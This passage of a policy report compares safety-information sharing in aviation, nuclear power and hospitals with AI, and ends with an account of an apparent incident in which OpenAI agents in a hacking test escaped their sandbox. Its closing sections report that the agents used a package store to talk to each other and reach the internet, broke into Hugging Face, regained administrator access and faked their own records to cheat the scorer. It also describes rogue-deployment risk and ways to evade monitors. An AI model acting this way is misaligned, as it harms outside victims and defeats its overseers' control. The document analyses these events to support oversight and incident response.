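
INPO does not replace the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to INPO's account in a May 2026 NRC report, it first tells the operator about a possible breach of federal rules. If the operator does not report the breach, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it.

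INPO's figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators earn more when their plants run. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

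### Legal privilege for hospitals

A 2005 law created a similar channel for US hospitals. A hospital can contract with a patient safety organisation (PSO), which analyses reports of harm and near misses and advises the hospital. A regulator or health insurer cannot serve as a PSO. Courts generally cannot demand material that a hospital prepares for and sends to its PSO, but a plaintiff can still obtain the patient's medical record.

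*The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) reviews the results for the health department's inspector general. In an earlier survey, more than half of acute-care hospitals were working with a patient safety organization (PSO), and almost all of these considered it worthwhile. The program has done much worse at national learning. PSOs can send data to a national database, but only three of the 44 known to work with hospitals did so in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000.

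One reason is that PSOs define harm differently, and converting their data to the national format costs money and brings them little benefit. Another is that some hospitals still do not trust the legal protection. State courts have interpreted it in conflicting ways, and some hospitals fear that other parts of the health department could use the database to punish them. Patient advocates, by contrast, worry that hospitals may send a report to a PSO just to keep it from the family. The inspector general's explanation draws on interviews with only five PSOs and four hospitals, so it does not show how common each problem is.

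There is little sign that care has become safer nationally. In 2008, 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered some harm from their care, and in 2018 the figure was 25%. Much else changed in those ten years, so the comparison does not isolate the law's effect.

Legal privilege also cannot help with harm that hospitals never record. In a July 2025 study, the inspector general found that hospitals had failed to record about half of harmful events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals investigated 17 of 48 recorded events, and that 11 of those investigations led to improvements. If these cases are typical, only about one harmful event in nine led to any change.

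### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing's staff had done much of that work for the MAX. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change.

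Sharing schemes were unlikely to find the fault because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. A pilot who encountered it could report only that the aircraft had dipped for no clear reason. CAST's figure of 13.9 planeloads covers only US airlines, so it excludes all 346 deaths. FAA (2022) acknowledged concerns about its oversight of certification and delegation while calling the safety record "otherwise excellent".

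Delegation is practical because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. INPO also relies on industry experts, but they review other operators' plants and don't answer to the managers of those plants. On the MAX, Boeing's own employees assessed the design that Boeing needed certified. An AI developer that tests its own model for a regulator would have the same conflict of interest, and the regulator would also need to know whenever the developer changed the model after the test.

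### The Davis-Besse reactor

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked out and eaten through the thick steel. This was a near miss, because the thin inner lining that remained still held the pressure.

The industry already knew that such leaks could cause corrosion. INPO reported in 2007 that there had been notable leaks since the early 1980s and an industry programme on damaged reactor materials from 1998, but INPO did not start detailed visits to check for this type of corrosion until 2003. It also reported that it had not given any plant its lowest score for over a decade, so it cannot have given Davis-Besse that score while the lid was corroding. The regulator also missed a chance to catch the problem sooner when it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002, although it had wanted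 such plants to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001.

INPO responded much faster to the discovery than it had to the earlier leaks. It blamed a weak safety culture in an analysis published that year, and it told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and resolve any warning sign that staff could not explain. INPO's teams later checked each plant's response. Important knowledge never reached the regulator in the Boeing case, whereas at Davis-Besse the operator, INPO and the regulator all had access to relevant warnings but did not act on them in time.

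### Which conditions hold for AI

The record suggests that rivals need four things to share safety information usefully: a recipient they trust, protection short of immunity, a regulator that backs the scheme, and a reason to care about one another's accidents.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Hospitals | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted recipient | NASA, which cannot punish | INPO, which the operators control | PSOs, but some hospitals distrust the national database | None for accidents; CAISI comes closest |
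| Limited protection | No penalty for honest mistakes reported quickly | Private reviews, but violations must reach the regulator | Courts cannot demand the reports but can see medical records | Mainly for cyber threats, under a law that keeps expiring |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The FAA can increase inspections | The NRC can enforce federal rules | The responsible agency cannot require PSOs to share data | Mostly missing in the United States |
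| Shared losses | Partial, because a crash can frighten all passengers | Strong, through the mutual insurer | Weak | Partial, because a serious accident can bring new rules for all |

Four schemes are too few to prove which condition matters most, but the hospitals' scheme has the weakest regulator, the smallest shared losses and the least evidence of success nationally.

An AI scheme could meet the first condition by law. Like NASA, CAISI has no power to fine anyone, but its closeness to the White House makes it a less neutral recipient of reports. Confidentiality is harder to provide than in aviation, where removing a pilot's name hides them among many thousands. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a description of an unusual fault may identify the one that reported it. The recipient could reduce this risk by first asking every developer to test for the fault, without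 revealing who had found it.

ASRS protects pilots who report safety problems from penalties from the regulator, but AI engineers may be more afraid of their employers, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest. If so, they would need protection from retaliation more than from fines.

The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them. No AI agency can waive a lawsuit by a customer or a state, so broader protection would have to come from legislation. The FAA's conditions would be a good starting point, since they reward quick reports of honest mistakes and exclude accidents. Under those conditions, OpenAI would have received no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face, but a developer whose agent tried and failed to leave a test could have reported the near miss safely. Some hospitals still doubt their protection twenty years after the 2005 law, which is a reason for an AI law to list precisely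 which records it covers.

No US agency can currently respond to an AI developer that ignores a shared warning the way the FAA can with an airline. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028 and may not cover the hazard in the warning. Until a regulator has that power, a scheme could copy INPO and take an unresolved fault to the company's chief executive and then to its board, but this would work only if companies had good reason to remain members.

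Airlines compete for the same passengers and still pool their data, so competition alone need not prevent sharing. But AI developers have a weaker reason to protect one another. One developer's accident may send customers to its rivals, and the people it harms are often outside the AI companies. Hugging Face was not a party to the test that led to its break-in, and patients do not choose the model behind a hospital's triage assistant.

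A mutual insurer for AI could make developers bear some of those losses. In the invented example of the office agent that deletes folders, a warning would have spared other companies' customers $60 million. Suppose five developers jointly insured such claims in equal shares. The developer that kept quiet would then pay $12 million of the loss. With a 2% chance that its silence became public, at a cost of $100 million, its expected cost of saying nothing would be

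0.02 × $100 million + $12 million = $14 million.

The developer would give the warning if it had a safe harbour, which cuts the cost of disclosure from $20 million to $8 million. Without the safe harbour, silence would still be cheaper. When the chance of exposure was so low, the safe harbour and a $150 million fine were not enough to get the developer to disclose, even together.

Under this arrangement, each developer would pay only a fifth of the insured losses it caused, so it might become less careful. NEIL limits this problem by reading INPO's reviews and taking the scores into account. An AI mutual would need similar access to evaluators' reports. The law would also have to let injured outsiders claim compensation, or the mutual would have few losses to share.

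AI also develops so quickly that a model may be obsolete before a review on INPO's two-year cycle reaches it. An airliner model, by contrast, flies for decades, so a lesson from one flight stays useful for years. INPO added continuous monitoring in 2014 and now sends the managers of each US plant a performance summary twice a quarter. Even that may be too slow for AI, and the five working days that ASRS allows for screening a report would be a better target.

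Some lessons stay useful longer because they concern a system's surroundings. From 2014 to 2023, the condition of airports was the most common subject of ASRS alerts, with 389 of 1,556, ahead of aircraft systems with 295. For AI, the surroundings include an agent's permissions, tools and test environment. In Irregular's tests, for instance, open internet connections let models from four developers reach real companies. A warning about such a connection would still be useful after all four developers had released new models.

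## Turning shared results into decisions

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the operator, the industry's inspectors and the regulator all had warnings of corrosion, but nobody acted in time. Partners who share results about an AI system could fail in the same way. They need to agree before the test what action each result requires and who has to take it.

### What the partners agree before the test

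To manage risks jointly, companies and governments need a common list of hazards, a common scale for judging them, thresholds set in advance, a named decision-maker, and a rule for handling disagreements.

Without a common list of hazards, two organisations that look for different ones can both truthfully report that they found no serious problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the written safety policies of 12 developers. The policies concentrate on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, and nine of the 12 contain no commitment to look for hazards outside the known categories. The risk that an AI office assistant sends a payslip to the wrong Maria would therefore get onto the list only if another partner, such as a company that uses the assistant, added it.

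Partners also need to mean the same thing by words such as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. Another developer may also use "low" differently. For frequent and limited harms, the partners can use numbers. If an office sends 500 messages a day through the assistant and 1% go to the wrong recipient, that is five errors a day. Someone who sends one message a week would see about one error every two years. The scale therefore has to include how often people use the system and how much harm each error does, as well as the error rate.

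Nuclear regulators show two ways to set a threshold. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year. At that limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one such accident in a century. The British regulator relies less on numbers and requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. A numerical limit is easier for an inspector to check, but the British rule gives operators a reason to improve beyond the minimum.

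Either kind of threshold has to be set before the results arrive, because a team that plans to launch in a week and has just measured a 2% error rate will easily find reasons to accept it.

Naming a decision-maker keeps each partner from waiting for the others. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, senior managers usually have the final say. OpenAI's leadership can accept the remaining risk, but its board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Both companies may consult outsiders, but they make the decision themselves.

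### What happens when a party ignores a framework

Governments and companies have written several frameworks that cover parts of this. They differ most in what follows if somebody disregards them.

| Framework | What the parties undertake | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | If a party ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Any organisation assigns responsibilities, maps its risks, measures them and manages them | Each organisation | Nothing, unless a contract or a law refers to it |
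| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers judge large-scale risks against levels they fix in advance, and usually bring in external evaluators | The developer, under the eye of the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the underlying law |
| International network's statement on risk assessment (2024) | Government institutes aim for assessments that are open, repeatable and useful for decisions | Each member | Nothing |
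| Developers' own safety frameworks | The developer tests for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards at thresholds it has chosen | The developer | Mostly bad publicity, though California can fine large developers |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies maintain internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Each company | No legal penalty |

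NIST's framework is the only one of the five that a hospital could follow as easily as a developer. It gives them a common vocabulary and a sequence of work. But it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a hospital and a vendor could both follow it and still reach opposite decisions about the same triage assistant.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) comes closest to describing a joint assessment. The network's members say they may assess risks together, and that assessments should inform concrete decisions and draw on the people a system affects. They say that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance", which is weaker than a promise to define it. Each member remains free to weigh risks and benefits in its own way. Two governments could therefore agree that an agent leaks data in 2% of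 tasks, and one could warn the public while the other did nothing.

The EU code has the most legal force. A developer that signs it has to set levels of acceptable risk, in measurable terms where possible, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It also has to arrange an independent external evaluation, with two main exceptions: when the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, and when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because there are only a few dozen auditing organisations in the world.

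A developer can decline to sign, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these duties concern systemic risks, which are large-scale risks such as a loss of control over AI. A break-in by a developer's AI agents could count as a sign of such a risk, but a misdirected payslip almost certainly would not.

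### Promises in developers' own frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 developers' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall by adopting commitments that others have already made.

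Anthropic scored 77% for promising to report test results to the public, governments and its own board, OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%, and the weakest developer scored 0%. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% for promising to share information with other developers and governments, but seven of the 12 developers scored 25% or less. OpenAI scored 10% because its policy mentions working with governments and industry without specifying what it would share. All 12 scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

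These figures measure written promises, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. For example, METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval goes beyond anything Stelling and colleagues found in the policies. Anthropic's scores also appear to predate the third version of its policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained that change at length, but xAI gave no clear explanation when it changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments in August 2025. A partner that relies on a developer's policy should therefore write the promises it needs into a contract.

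None of the 12 policies sets a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Some also tie the company's standard to its rivals' conduct. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models and weaker protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If two developers have such clauses, each can cite the other as a reason to lower its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum defends flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. A threshold that applied to all developers would address both concerns.

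California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal weight by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A company that commits to little in its framework is therefore less likely to be fined for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The White House accord avoids this by giving all six signatories the same duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies' commitments include ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That makes the accord more relevant to accidents than most developers' policies. It also requires an independent committee of each company's board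 to make sure that the problems auditors identify get fixed.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, so two auditors could judge the same behaviour differently. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards. If they agreed at those meetings on a threshold and a test for unintended access, the accord would contain most of what a joint scheme needs, although a signatory could still ignore an audit result without breaking the law.

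### One assessment of four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the closest thing so far to a joint assessment of accident risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR asked whether AI agents working inside each company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing about it or allowing it. Such an event would be an accident if nobody wanted it to happen.

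The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). The evidence included an exercise in which a METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

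METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months as the agents improved. Agents can do harm while a company is still testing them, so METR's conclusion, which covers the companies' internal use as a whole, is more useful for preventing accidents than a test of one model shortly before release.

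METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what unpublished information METR could use in the public report, but METR did not need their approval to publish it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR considers this an improvement on earlier contracts, which required a company's approval for some reports.

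The report also describes the arrangement's weaknesses with unusual frankness. Any company could have left before approving its information, and METR would not have disclosed this, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR let the companies remove or anonymise unpublished details, and objected only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because it depends on good relations with them.

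A customer choosing between two developers would have wanted those comparisons. But if METR had insisted on ranking the companies, the one that expected to come last would have had good reason to leave. A later assessment could deal with this by naming every company that starts and reporting any that drop out. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

The four companies faced the same hazard and shared a method for assessing it, but they had not agreed on a threshold for acceptable risk, and no company had to change anything because of the result. When METR found that small rogue deployments were plausible, it was up to each company to decide whether that was acceptable.

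### The developer argues and the evaluator criticises

By contrast, METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports by examining each claim in Anthropic's argument that a risk is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately grades the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the evidence, then states whether METR agrees. It calls a disagreement minor if it is very unlikely to affect the main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion.

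One significant disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on simple harmful tendencies without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could miss them. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, largely because the model was not capable enough.

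Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Because the review began before publication, Anthropic was able to correct part of its argument before anyone relied on it.

Separate grades also show when a developer reaches a plausible conclusion on poor evidence, which a bare statement of agreement would hide. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted an employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no". METR agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that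 the model had automated research in an important field.

A review of this kind can go deeper than an assessment of four companies at once, but the developer chooses the claims and usually invites the reviewer. Anthropic partly addresses this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its ordinary management that can request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

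METR's November review shows that a threshold can remain in dispute even after outsiders have seen the evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

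Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had removed a good deal from METR's review because it feared giving rivals a guide to faster progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

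The company that wrote the threshold therefore also decides whether it has crossed that threshold, and outsiders cannot fully check the evidence. The interval is also wide. If a threshold were exactly twice the earlier speed, METR's best estimate would fall just below it and the upper end of the interval well above it, so the partners would need to agree beforehand whether the best estimate or the upper end counts.

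### Two results and a 1% threshold

The payslip test can show how much depends on that choice. Suppose the partners agree that the developer may release the office assistant only if it writes to the wrong person in fewer than 1% of runs. The developer finds no failures in 1,000 runs, so by the 3/*n* rule the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The evaluator finds four failures in 200 runs, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%.

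| Rule the partners agreed on | Figure that counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's rate must be below 1% | 0% | Release |
| All the runs together must show a rate below 1% | 4 in 1,200, or about 0.3% | Release |
| The average of the two rates must be below 1% | Exactly 1% | Hold |
| Each party's rate must be below 1% | 2%, from the evaluator | Hold |
| Each party's upper limit must be below 1% | About 5%, from the evaluator | Hold |
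| The release goes ahead unless a party's lower limit is above 1% | About 0.5%, from the evaluator | Release |

Every rule in the table sounds reasonable, so partners who had not chosen one beforehand could each pick the rule that suited them. The last two rows differ only in the burden of proof. If the decision depends on the upper limit, the partners have to show that the assistant is safe enough, whereas if it depends on the lower limit, somebody has to show that the assistant is too dangerous.

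Sample size matters under both rules. An evaluator with 200 runs could never clear the assistant under the upper-limit rule, because even zero failures would give an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%. Under the lower-limit rule, the assistant could fail five of 200 runs and still be released. An agreement that uses either rule should therefore set a minimum number of runs.

Before averaging the results, the partners should check whether the two tests measured the same thing. If the assistant had the same failure rate in both, each of the four failures would have had about a 1 in 6 chance of occurring in the evaluator's runs. The chance that all four did would be about (1/6)<sup>4</sup>, or roughly 1 in 1,300. The difference between the results almost certainly has a cause other than luck, and pooling them would hide that difference because the developer's more numerous runs would dominate the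 average.

The partners can look for the cause in this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

- Read the evaluator's four failures and confirm that each message really went to the wrong person.
- Compare the model versions, instructions, tools and filters.
- Have people reread a random sample of the developer's passes, in case an AI grader missed failures.
- Check whether the four failures come from four scenarios or from repeats of one.
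- Compare the mix of scenarios with what users actually ask for.

Suppose the last check explains the difference. Two people shared a first name in 50 of the evaluator's 200 scenarios, and all four failures occurred in those 50. The developer took its 1,000 scenarios from ordinary requests, and only about 20 involved a shared name. At a failure rate of 4 in 50, or 8%, the developer would have had about a 19% chance of seeing no failures in those 20 (0.92<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.19), so the two results are compatible.

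If *s* is the share of requests that involve a shared name, and the assistant makes no errors elsewhere, the overall failure rate is about

*s* × 8%.

In an office where *s* is 2%, the best estimate of the rate is 0.16%. Even if the true rate for shared names were 19%, the top of its interval, and the rate for other requests were the highest consistent with the clean runs, the total would stay below 1%. In an office where *s* is 20%, the best estimate is 1.6%, which is above the threshold. The sensible decision is to make the assistant ask for confirmation whenever two names match, test that change, and restrict the release to offices like the first until the change works.

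If the checks find nothing, the agreement should provide for a deciding test, such as 1,000 new scenarios that both sides accept and the evaluator runs. If the passing threshold is at most four failures, a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. The release should wait until the test is over. Anyone who overrides the result should have to do so in writing and give the reasons to every partner and to the company's board.

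### Who should have the last word

When the partners still disagree, either the developer or a government has to decide. In other dangerous industries, it is normally the government. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that public agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, while companies must prove they stay within it. A nuclear operator, for example, cannot run a plant without a licence, which the regulator can withdraw.

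The main argument for a similar veto over AI is that the developer earns the revenue from an early release, while much of the damage from an accident falls on customers and strangers. A veto would also apply to every developer under the same law, so a company would not lose customers to those competitors by waiting. Developers also could not rewrite the law themselves, as they can a company policy.

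Defenders of the developer's discretion can answer that the developer knows its system best and can switch it off within minutes. A nuclear regulator can apply its 1-in-10,000 limit because engineers have decades of experience calculating how reactors fail. Nobody can yet calculate the probability of a rogue deployment in that way, so an official with a veto would often have to rely on judgement. CAISI, with its small budget and rapid changes of director, would struggle to exercise that judgement across five or more developers. An administration could also use a veto to punish a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry hard to dismiss. Delay can also do harm, if a hospital has to keep using an older, less accurate assistant.

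Congress may have to decide how easily the executive branch can block a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic's leaked draft bill seems to set an "enormously high bar" for doing so. A high bar protects companies from political interference, but it could also make the power useless in the first days after an alarming result, when there is still little evidence.

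Both concerns are reasonable, and separating a short hold from a lasting ban would address them. An agency could order a hold of, say, 30 days when a qualified evaluator reports that a system has crossed an agreed threshold for a severe hazard. That would be long enough to compare logs and run the deciding test. The hold would then lapse unless the agency used evidence from that test to convince a court to extend it. The European Commission already has a stronger power in reserve, since it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine a developer that refuses.

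A government agency should be able to hold a model before its public release. METR was concerned about agents that companies use internally, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so an agency that could only block sales could not have prevented either. For smaller hazards, such as the misdirected payslip, the burden of a government hold would outweigh its benefit. In those cases the developer can decide whether to release the model, provided that customers receive both sets of results and can refuse the product.

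## Reporting incidents and investigating them jointly

Tests and thresholds will not prevent every accident, so the partners also have to agree on how each will respond to one. These responses often involve overlapping steps. For example, a company may still be shutting down an agent while it works out whom to warn.

| Step | Who acts | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer or deployer that runs the system, or the victim | Monitoring, and logs that staff can search months later |
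| Contain | Whoever runs the system | Authority to stop it before anyone knows the cause |
| Warn those affected | The developer, or the deployer if it noticed first | An emergency contact at the victim |
| Report | The developer or deployer | A clear rule on what to report, to whom and by when |
| Investigate | Investigators from outside the company, with its help and the victim's | Complete records and a copy of the system |
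| Publish | The investigators | The right to publish, with narrow redactions |
| Change the tests | The partners who run the common test | Enough detail to recreate the situation |

After a near miss, there may be no victim to warn, but the other steps still matter because the next agent in the same situation may cause harm. OpenAI had several near misses in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

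### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal store, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands in 41 parts of its live dataset service and copy four private collections of code.

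The company had already seen warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the package store, and an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter settings and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

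Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand its significance. Someone who knew only about the crash could reasonably have treated it as a fault in one server.

OpenAI is now writing rules on which agent behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause a test. In July it would also have helped if someone outside the team had checked the repaired store for escape routes before the tests restarted.

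On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package store's software, about the weakness the agents had used. Such warnings are normal practice in computer security, but they do not alert other AI developers that their own agents might start using a package store to talk to one another.

### The victim published first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attacker from its systems, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents but could not yet link it to any company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

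OpenAI found the connection after a separate alarm on 19 July, when agents broke further into its own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI announced its role the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

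OpenAI might have made the connection without the public notice, since the credentials pointed to Hugging Face. But because both companies were already investigating, they could compare evidence within hours. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, it would have had no list of stolen credentials to compare.

Containing the agents took longer than finding them. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Responders had to remove what the agents left behind as well as stop them. In UK AISI's hacking test, later agents also found accounts and files from earlier ones.

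Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The commercial models it tried refused because their filters could not distinguish investigators from criminals, an obstacle other victims are likely to face. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. A joint scheme could avoid this delay by checking investigators' identities beforehand and giving them access to models without those filters.

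### Three visits instead of one

OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee investigate on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July.

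The plan was for two days. The investigators ended up spending six, because the records they first received turned out to be incomplete.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity |
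| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Over 90% of the activity, and the first evidence that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader records but offered to go ahead without them if the report could state the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting the records would take a long time. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, found a similar gap, and assembled the fuller set of records.

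On the third visit, the investigators could now trace 93 of a new sample of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They linked six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the standard 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. Any investigation that depends on a company's selection of records could use this kind of check if it has a second source to compare them with, such as the message board here.

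The fuller records also showed that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that handed out tasks to hundreds of others. The investigators had mistaken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. This last figure is less reliable than the number of agents using the board, because an AI model judged which agents had joined the attack, whereas a simple text search identified most of the board's users.

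ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to generate the "flag", a piece of secret data that proves a break-in. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they tried to fake or erase the evidence. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. At least 96 agents' transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained small successful tests of faking the evidence.

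The two published accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Better protection for answer keys would not stop agents that were looking for the scorer's code. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would not know that the agents' aim was an open question.

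In three to six cases, an agent briefly considered alerting a human. None did.

### What they could not establish

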